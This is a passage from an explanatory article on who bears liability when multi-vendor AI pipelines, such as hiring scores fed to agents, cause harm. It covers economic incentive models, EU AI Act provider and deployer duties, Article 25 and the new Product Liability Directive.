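This seems to conflict with the earlier example, in which a 30–70 split stopped both companies from acting. Unlike the companies in that example, Tsoy's negotiate over safety as well as fees. If the vendor and employer did the same, the employer could pay the vendor slightly more than 2 to test. The total would fall from 10 to 6, and both could benefit. How the law divides liability therefore matters most when companies can't make such a deal or can't check that the other side kept it.

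Both papers are theoretical, so neither shows how real companies responded to a rule.

### How far upstream rules reach

These models have only two levels, but many pipelines have more. Hopkins and colleagues represent an AI supply chain as a network, with an arrow from each component to whatever someone builds on it. In one of their examples, a tool that reads scanned documents feeds a text extraction tool. That tool feeds a model that predicts candidates' quality, which in turn feeds a hiring product. A rule for the first tool affects every product built on it, directly or indirectly, including products its developer has never heard of.

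An upstream duty can reach a product without making it safer. In the bird experiment, downstream developers could undo the fairness built into an upstream model. Other upstream choices cannot be reversed downstream, a situation that Hopkins and colleagues call "dispersed control". Upstream duties are most valuable for faults that nobody downstream can repair. Customers need a duty as well for properties they can easily remove.

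Duties on buyers to check their suppliers work only for the parts of the supply chain that buyers can see. An employer might buy a score and an agent from different companies without learning that both rely on the same general-purpose model two steps back in the chain.

A rule about products built on a model could also affect the model's next version. Hopkins and colleagues describe products that use a language model to write articles or CVs, which the model's developer later collects as training data. Cen and colleagues hope that mapping the links between organisations will show where regulators can intervene most effectively. Their map can show which companies a rule might reach, but estimating how much safer the rule would make those companies' products requires testing the products.

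### Caps, indemnities and insurance

Contracts can undo the incentives that the law creates. Suppose the vendor must compensate the employer for harm caused by a faulty score, but the contract caps its liability at 20. Testing costs the vendor 2 but reduces its expected payments by only 6% of 20, or 1.2, so it doesn't test. The employer bears the other 80, so it reviews the rejections, which costs 3 and saves it 3.2. The total cost is then 9, but it would have been 6 if the vendor had tested instead.

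Raising the cap slightly can make matters worse. With a cap of 30, the vendor still doesn't test, and the employer's review now costs more than it saves. The vendor has a reason to test only if the cap exceeds about 33. An employer with enough bargaining power could instead require the test in the contract and ask for the results, but a small employer may have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

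A disclaimer can have the same effect as a very low cap. If a vendor could avoid all liability by stating that employers shouldn't reject people on the score alone, it would gain nothing by testing what happens when they do, even if it knew that many did. An indemnity, in which the employer promises to cover the vendor's losses, could also let a vendor that has to compensate an applicant recover the money from the employer.

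Such terms bind only the companies that agree to them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that contracts allocate losses between the provider and deployer but not to the person harmed. It applies Shavell's analysis to AI agents and warns that any party not exposed to liability will invest too little in prevention. In its example, which resembles a moral crumple zone, the person who signs off the final action can be held liable but whoever designed the faulty component can't.

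EU law requires written agreements between some AI suppliers and their customers, but an agreement to share information doesn't by itself decide who pays.

Insurance can weaken or strengthen the incentive to test. If a policy covers the full harm and costs 10 whether or not the vendor tests, testing saves the vendor nothing. If the insurer charges 4 to vendors that test and 10 to those that don't, a test that costs 2 lowers the premium by 6. The insurer then needs evidence that the test is good, which gives the vendor a reason to keep records.

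An insurer that can't assess the risk might exclude automated decisions from the policy. The vendor would then bear the full loss, which would give it more reason to test if it had enough money to pay. If it didn't, applicants could be left with a valid claim against an insolvent company.

### Companies that can't pay and people who don't sue

Economists call a company that can't pay for the harm it causes "judgment-proof". If the harm is 100, a vendor with assets of 20 has the same weak incentive to test as one whose liability is capped at 20. If nobody else is liable for the remaining 80, the applicants bear that loss. Compulsory insurance or joint liability would help. A regulator could also require the test before the vendor sells any scores, so that the duty doesn't depend on the vendor's ability to pay later.

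Liability is also a weak incentive when few people claim compensation. If only a tenth of the harm leads to compensation, the vendor's expected damages without a test fall from 10 to 1, and testing saves it 0.6. Many applicants won't know that a faulty score led to their rejection, and for those who do, a lawsuit may cost more than they could recover.

Shavell observes that people's private reasons to sue generally differ from what would be best for society. An applicant who lost £500 has no financial reason to spend £5,000 on a case, even if winning would make the vendor fix a model that scores thousands of others. Class actions and fixed damages, like those in the Fair Credit Reporting Act, reduce this problem by making small claims worth bringing, but someone still has to discover the fault.

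Fines can work without applicants suing, but only if regulators detect violations. Laufer et al. and Tsoy both assume that regulators can enforce their rules, but New York City found only one violation where state auditors found at least 17 potential ones. If a regulator caught one in 17 vendors that skipped a £2,000 test, the fine would have to exceed £34,000 to make testing the cheaper choice. A duty to file the results would need a much smaller fine, because the regulator could easily see which vendors had filed nothing.

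## How EU law divides the duties

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, relies mainly on duties that a regulator can check before a system harms anyone. Companies must test and document certain AI systems and register them in an EU database, even if nobody sues. Most of these duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer, meaning whoever uses the system in its professional work, has fewer duties.

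If the employer in the hiring example recruits in the EU, the integrator is the provider of the finished product and the employer is the deployer. The vendor has duties as the integrator's supplier, and it is also the provider of its scoring system if it markets that system itself. The Act therefore comes close to making one party responsible for the whole pipeline, as long as it is clear which company assembled it.

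The duties for hiring systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on 8 July as Regulation 2026/1744, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The same date applies to other sensitive uses, such as credit scoring. The duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, now apply from 2 August 2028.

The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the matching part of the Act. By October 2026 only one such standard had appeared, on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date. Vendors therefore still have no official standard for testing a hiring score.

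A vendor that sold at least one unit of a system before a cut-off date can keep selling the same type and model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. That gives vendors a reason to sell early and describe later updates as minor. Talenteria, for example, said it had updated its AI models and scoring logic after Privacy International's tests, and it isn't obvious whether such an update would count as a significant change.

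### Why ranking applicants is high-risk

The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists eight sensitive areas, and point 4(a) covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, such as those that target job adverts, analyse and filter applications, or evaluate candidates.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, interpret this broadly. It is enough that a system's evaluation "appreciably influences" the decision, even if it doesn't determine who gets the job. The examples include tools that give applicants scores, "top 5" rankings or labels such as "high fit" and "low fit", even when recruiters can override them. Workday's match labels and letter grades look very similar.

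Whether a system is high-risk depends on the use its provider intends, which regulators can infer from its adverts and sales material as well as its instructions. If a company markets a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as intended. DLA Piper (2026) points out that many companies advertise general-purpose AI for recruitment, and that a sentence in their terms of service may not exempt them from the high-risk rules. Talenteria's statement that employers shouldn't rely solely on its product would be an even weaker defence, because a score that is one input among several still evaluates the candidate.

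Adding a human reviewer doesn't change a system's high-risk classification, because it doesn't change what the system is for. One of the Commission's examples is a background-check tool whose risk labels can exclude applicants before a caseworker reads their file. The tool is still high-risk even though the process formally includes human review.

### The exemption, and why profiling removes it

Article 6(3) exempts a system in a sensitive area if it doesn't materially influence decisions. The provider has to show that the system meets at least one of four conditions:

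- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human assessment.
- It performs a preparatory task, such as indexing files before someone assesses them.

The Commission interprets all four exemptions narrowly. A preparatory tool can give a recruiter general information, but it no longer qualifies once it recommends something about a particular person, because that recommendation is part of the assessment. Software that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" doesn't qualify either, because someone may never read the ones labelled "less useful".

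A provider decides for itself whether its system is exempt. Before selling the system, it must write down its reasons and register the system in the EU database. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but still requires providers to register. The Commission encourages buyers to look up the entry, which an employer could do in a few minutes before signing a contract. Regulators can overrule the provider, and can fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

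No exemption is available if the system profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their likely performance at work, and a match score does this. The vendor in the earlier example designed its score only to set the order in which recruiters read applications, so it might have argued that the score was preparatory work. That argument fails because the score profiles applicants, even if a recruiter eventually reads every application.

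The profiling rule also affects employers that want to check their recruiters. An AI tool that looks for bias in past hiring decisions can be exempt if the data is anonymous and the tool plays no part in current decisions. If the tool evaluates individual recruiters, it profiles them and can't be exempt. Since the Act covers only AI systems, the employer could still count each recruiter's overrides in a spreadsheet, subject to data protection law.

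### Several systems that count as one

In the part of the draft that matters most for pipelines, the Commission would classify several AI systems as a single system when they work together and their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. Otherwise a company could avoid the rules by splitting a high-risk system into harmless-looking parts. The draft applies the same principle to AI agents that work through a series of linked actions.

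A part can keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and its output doesn't materially influence how anyone examines an individual case. In the table below, the middle column follows the Commission's examples, and the last column applies the Commission's rule on combinations to the hiring pipeline.

| Component | On its own | As part of the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Model that scores and ranks applicants | High-risk | High-risk |
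| Agent that finds interview times and sends reminders | Exempt | High-risk if it also rejects people based on the score |
| Tool that sorts CV details into a searchable database | Exempt | Probably high-risk if the scoring model uses its output |
| Check of a professional registration, with the result "confirmed" or "not confirmed" | Exempt | Probably high-risk if the agent rejects everyone marked "not confirmed" |
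| Email acknowledging an application | Exempt | Exempt |

The Act requires a provider to test its system, so what has to be tested depends on where the system ends. If the score and the agent are separate systems and the agent is exempt, the vendor has to test the score, but nobody has to test what the agent does with it. If they are one system, its provider has to test the assembled pipeline. In the earlier example of two filters that each passed equal numbers from both groups, only a test of the assembled pipeline would be sure to expose the ratio of 0.5.

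The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 June 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. By early December the Commission had not announced a final version.

### What the provider and the employer must do

Once the rules apply, the provider's main duties in the hiring example will come mostly from Articles 9 to 19, 72 and 73, and the employer's from Article 26.

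| Subject | Provider | Employer, as deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test before sale against measures and thresholds chosen in advance; examine the data for bias | No general duty to test; make sure any input data it controls is relevant and representative |
| Instructions | State the system's accuracy, its known limits and how to interpret its output | Follow the instructions |
| Logs | Build in automatic logging; keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
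| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assign people who have the competence, training and authority to do so |
| Monitoring | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life | Monitor the system; if it appears to pose a risk, stop using it and tell the provider and regulator |
| Serious incidents | Report to the regulator, normally within 15 days | Tell the provider immediately, then the regulator |
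| Information for applicants | Design the system so that the employer can interpret its output | Tell applicants that it is using the system |

Under the Act, the provider of a hiring system assesses its own compliance, and no outside body has to check its tests before the system goes on sale.

Neither list fully covers the cutoff. The provider has to consider how customers are likely to use its system, so it should test a range of cutoffs. If the provider approves cutoffs up to 0.4 in its instructions and an employer uses 0.6, the employer has broken its duty to follow those instructions. But if the instructions don't mention cutoffs, the employer has no clear duty to test the one it picks.

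Article 27 could have filled this gap, because it requires some deployers to assess how their use of a system could affect people's rights. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A bank must therefore do this assessment before it uses a credit score, but an ordinary private employer can start using a hiring score without one.

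The six-month minimum for logs is also short. A rejected applicant may take longer than that just to find out that the employer used AI. The provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years, so an investigator might learn how the model worked in general but not what it did with one person's application. The Act also doesn't list the details that a hiring system's logs must contain, so a provider could record the score and leave out the cutoff.

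The monitoring rules address pipelines more directly. Article 72 requires a provider's monitoring to analyse, where relevant, how its system interacts with other AI systems. A vendor that knows its scores go to an agent would therefore have to look beyond its own model, and would need data from the integrator to do so. Deployers may supply such data, but the Article doesn't give the vendor unrestricted access to it. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans.

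Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so discriminatory rejections could count. The provider has to report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or probably did, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. It can't wait for a full investigation into whether the score, the cutoff or the agent was at fault.

For human oversight, the provider has to help reviewers stay aware of automation bias, and the employer has to give them training and authority. Neither has to prove that the reviewers catch bad scores, which matters because reviewers in several experiments followed bad advice that they were free to reject.

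If a decision seriously affects an applicant, she can ask the employer to explain the system's role in it and the main reasons for it. The employer may know little about how the model works, so its explanation will often be only as good as the provider's instructions.

### Testing for bias with sensitive data

A company can't compare how its system treats different ethnic groups without knowing which applicants belong to each, and data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias when no other data would do. The Omnibus extended this permission to deployers in a new Article 4a. An employer could therefore use the data to test its own cutoff for bias, but the article doesn't require it to.

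A company that uses sensitive data under Article 4a must not transmit it to other parties or give them access to it, a condition that makes a pipeline with several suppliers harder to test. Taken literally, it stops an employer from sending its applicants' ethnicity to the vendor. It also stops five employers from pooling such data to check whether one score is leading them all to reject the same people.

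The companies can avoid part of the problem if the vendor sends the employer each applicant's score instead. The employer then works out each group's pass rate at each cutoff and returns only the totals. That would be enough to detect a ratio of 0.72 at a cutoff of 0.6, but not to tell whether the same people fail at several employers, because totals don't identify individuals.

### How a customer becomes a provider

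Article 25 allows the provider's duties to move down the chain. Any other company, including the employer, becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does one of three things:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. In this case only, a contract can allocate the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
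- It changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. Moving the cutoff within the range given in the instructions is ordinary use. An employer that replaced the scoring model, or let an agent designed only to make suggestions reject people, would be much more likely to become the provider. Many cases fall in between, such as adding new criteria to the score.

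The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Its list of planned guidance, reproduced in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, also includes guidelines on substantial modification. The Commission had not announced a final version of either set by early December 2026.

When a customer takes over, the original company stops being the provider of that particular system but has to help its successor. The 2024 Act described this help only in general terms. The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, lists three things it must include where relevant:

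- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess whether the system complies;
- known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

Under the second item, a vendor that knew its model marked down people who had cared for a relative would have to tell the new provider. The third would let the new provider run its own applicants through the model instead of relying on the vendor's test results. But the vendor can still protect its trade secrets, and it can't disclose faults it never looked for.

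A company can opt out of giving this help by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The opt-out suits the maker of a general office agent but makes no sense for the vendor of a hiring score, whose product is high-risk from the start. An employer that ignores the restriction and uses the office agent to reject applicants takes on all the provider's duties and has no right to the maker's help under this part of the Article.

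Article 25 also covers suppliers whose components go into someone else's high-risk system. The supplier and the provider must have a written agreement that sets out the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply. In the hiring example, the integrator would need one agreement with the vendor and another with the developer of the general-purpose model, since the Omnibus added AI models to the list of components. This requirement gives a small integrator a legal argument when a large vendor refuses to share its test results. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may publish free template contract terms, but companies don't have to use them.

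Suppliers of free and open-source components do not need a written agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose model, in which case they do. It is hard to see how that requirement would work for a model that anyone can download, because its developer may never learn that an integrator has used it.

### What the developer of the general-purpose model owes

Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to prepare documentation for regulators and for companies that build AI systems on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The AI Act questions you can now ask your supplier* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the Commission sent several developers requests for information about security, external evaluations and monitoring in late August.

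Heaton advises small businesses that they can now use these duties to question their suppliers, and counts any business that builds a product or process on someone else's model as a "downstream provider". The Act's definition is narrower, covering only providers of AI systems that integrate a model. The integrator can therefore demand the developer's documentation, but an employer that only uses the finished product has to ask the integrator for it.

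Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them for "systemic" risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission says a model's autonomy and use of tools can count towards placing it in this class, which makes the duties relevant to agents. The Act has no separate category for agents, so they fall under the ordinary rules for AI systems and models.

A voluntary code of practice describes these companies' internal duties in more detail. Under Commitment 8, developers assign four responsibilities for systemic risk: overseeing it, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) compares this with practice in other safety-critical industries. Because the code divides duties within one company, it doesn't specify what that company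 owes an employer three steps down the chain.

The Omnibus also divides supervision between the AI Office and national regulators. The AI Office supervises an AI system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model underneath it, with some exceptions. National regulators normally supervise other systems. In the hiring example, the AI Office would supervise the developer's model and a national regulator would supervise the integrator's product, so investigating one wrongful rejection might require both authorities.

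### When the employer joins the parts itself

Suppose an employer buys a score from the vendor and a general-purpose office agent from another company. The employer connects them and tells the agent to reject everyone who scores below 0.2. No integrator has sold the combination, which raises the question of who its provider is.

The vendor remains the provider of the scoring system it sold. Who counts as the agent's provider depends on how its maker advertised it. If the maker clearly excluded high-risk uses, the employer has changed the agent's purpose and becomes its provider under Article 25. If the maker promoted the agent for recruitment, or for nearly everything, the Commission would regard it as high-risk from the start, and the maker would already be its provider.

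The Commission's draft would treat the score and the agent as one high-risk system, but it doesn't specify who the provider is when a customer has put that system together. Its approach is also somewhat circular. Whether a combination is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the purpose intended by the provider, so a regulator would need to know who the provider is before it could establish what the provider intended.

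The employer is probably the provider under the Act. The Act's definition includes a company that develops a system and puts it into service for its own use, and the employer alone chose to combine these two products. If the employer were only a deployer, no company would have to test the combination, and anyone could avoid the provider's duties by buying the parts separately. The Commission says it wants to prevent that kind of avoidance.

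The opposing argument is that employers connect software all the time. If each connection counts as developing an AI system, thousands of ordinary businesses will have to run a risk management system, write technical documentation and assess their own compliance. Many could not do this well. An employer may also neither understand nor control the parts it connects, which is the problem Reed and colleagues and Sharma and Molamohammadi described.

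| How the pipeline came about | Likely provider of the combination |
|---|---|
| The integrator sells a finished product under its own name | Integrator |
| The employer puts its own brand on that product | Employer, unless a contract allocates the duties differently |
| The employer connects the score to an agent whose maker excluded high-risk uses | Employer, with no right to the maker's help under the successor rules |
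| The employer connects the score to an agent whose maker promotes it for recruitment | Probably the employer, although the agent's maker is the provider of the agent |
| The employer connects the score to a simple script that rejects everyone below the cutoff | No new provider; the vendor remains the provider of the score |

The last row shows an odd result. A script that compares two numbers isn't an AI system under the Act, so there is no second AI system to combine with the first, and the employer remains a deployer that has chosen how to use the score. If the employer replaces the script with a language model that follows the same rule, it may become a provider, even though it would reject the same applicants. The distinction makes some sense because a language model, unlike a script, might depart from the rule, but the employer's cutoff needs testing in both cases.

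An employer that becomes the provider can use the written agreement rule to ask both suppliers for help. The opt-out removes only the duty to help a successor, so as Article 25 is worded, the agent's maker would still need an agreement if it supplies its product for a high-risk system. A maker that has forbidden such uses will presumably refuse to sign one. The employer would then be safest choosing another agent or buying a finished product from an integrator that has tested the combination.

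### Who pays when a pipeline causes damage

The AI Act doesn't give people a right to compensation. They need to claim it under other laws, including the new Product Liability Directive, which replaces the 1985 directive. The new directive covers products that companies market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that day to write it into national law. Injured people will rely on the national law, so a late or faulty one could delay or complicate their claims.

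The new Directive makes clear that software is a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it online. A person who suffers damage doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding whether a product is defective, courts also have to consider how it could foreseeably interact with other products.

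Suppose a hospital uses a pipeline to manage appointments. A vendor's model scores how urgently each patient needs to see a doctor, and an integrator's agent postpones the appointments of patients with low scores. A man with heart disease wrongly gets a low score, the agent postpones his appointment, and he has a heart attack.

If the score was defective, he can claim against the integrator as the manufacturer of the whole product. He can also claim against the vendor, because its defective component made the product defective. The two are jointly liable, so he can recover full compensation from either. Neither can use a contract to limit what it owes him.

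The vendor has a special defence if the fault lay in the design of the finished product or in the integrator's instructions. For example, the vendor might have designed the score only to set the order in which doctors read files, and the integrator might have decided to use it to postpone appointments. If the vendor proves this, the integrator alone is liable. A vendor that had advertised its score for automatic postponement would struggle to use the defence. Both companies therefore have a good reason to put the intended use in writing.

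The Directive lets a small or very small software vendor have the integrator agree in advance not to recover from it any compensation the integrator pays to a patient. The patient can still sue the vendor, but the agreement weakens the vendor's incentive to test, as a cap on its liability would.

If the hospital had bought the score and the agent separately and connected them, it might be the manufacturer, because the Directive includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. It is again uncertain whether connecting two products amounts to developing a new one.

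The Directive also helps claimants when evidence is missing. If a company refuses a court order to disclose the evidence it has, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. An integrator that never kept logs has none to disclose, but the court must make the same presumption if a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Once the AI Act's logging rules apply, a patient could argue that a high-risk system without logs breaks such a rule.

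### Is a wrongful rejection "damage"?

The Directive covers only some kinds of harm to individuals:

| Harm | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| A patient's heart attack after the agent postpones an appointment | Yes, as personal injury |
| A medically recognised psychological illness | Yes, as personal injury |
| An agent deletes someone's family photos | Yes, as loss of data |
| An agent deletes a freelancer's business files | No, because the files are for professional use |
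| A qualified applicant loses a job and the salary | No |
| A borrower has to take a more expensive loan | No |

A wrongful rejection therefore doesn't by itself trigger liability under the Directive. The Directive's introductory text names pure economic loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination as harms that do not trigger liability on their own. These are the harms that scoring pipelines in hiring and credit are most likely to cause.

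A rejected applicant who developed a recognised depressive illness might have a claim, which could include earnings she lost because of the illness. But few applicants are likely to succeed, because they would have to persuade a court that an inaccurate hiring score is unsafe and that the score caused their illness.

She has a better chance under other laws. EU equality law prohibits discrimination in hiring, and once she establishes facts that suggest it, the employer has to prove that it didn't discriminate. This mainly helps against the employer, and only if the rejection is connected to a protected characteristic such as sex, age or ethnic origin. It wouldn't help someone who scored 0.15 because the model misread the layout of her CV.

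The GDPR may cover that case, because it lets people claim compensation for financial loss or distress caused by a breach, such as an unlawful automated decision. If the vendor's score itself counts as a decision, as SCHUFA's did, the vendor could be liable as well as the employer. The GDPR also makes companies jointly liable for damage from the same processing. The applicant would still have to prove that she suffered damage and that the breach caused it, which is difficult when nobody knows whether she would have got the job.

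The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made it easier to obtain evidence about high-risk systems and to prove that a company's fault caused the harm. It could have helped people with discrimination claims, which the Product Liability Directive leaves out. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so an applicant whose claim falls outside equality law and the GDPR has to rely on her country's general liability law.
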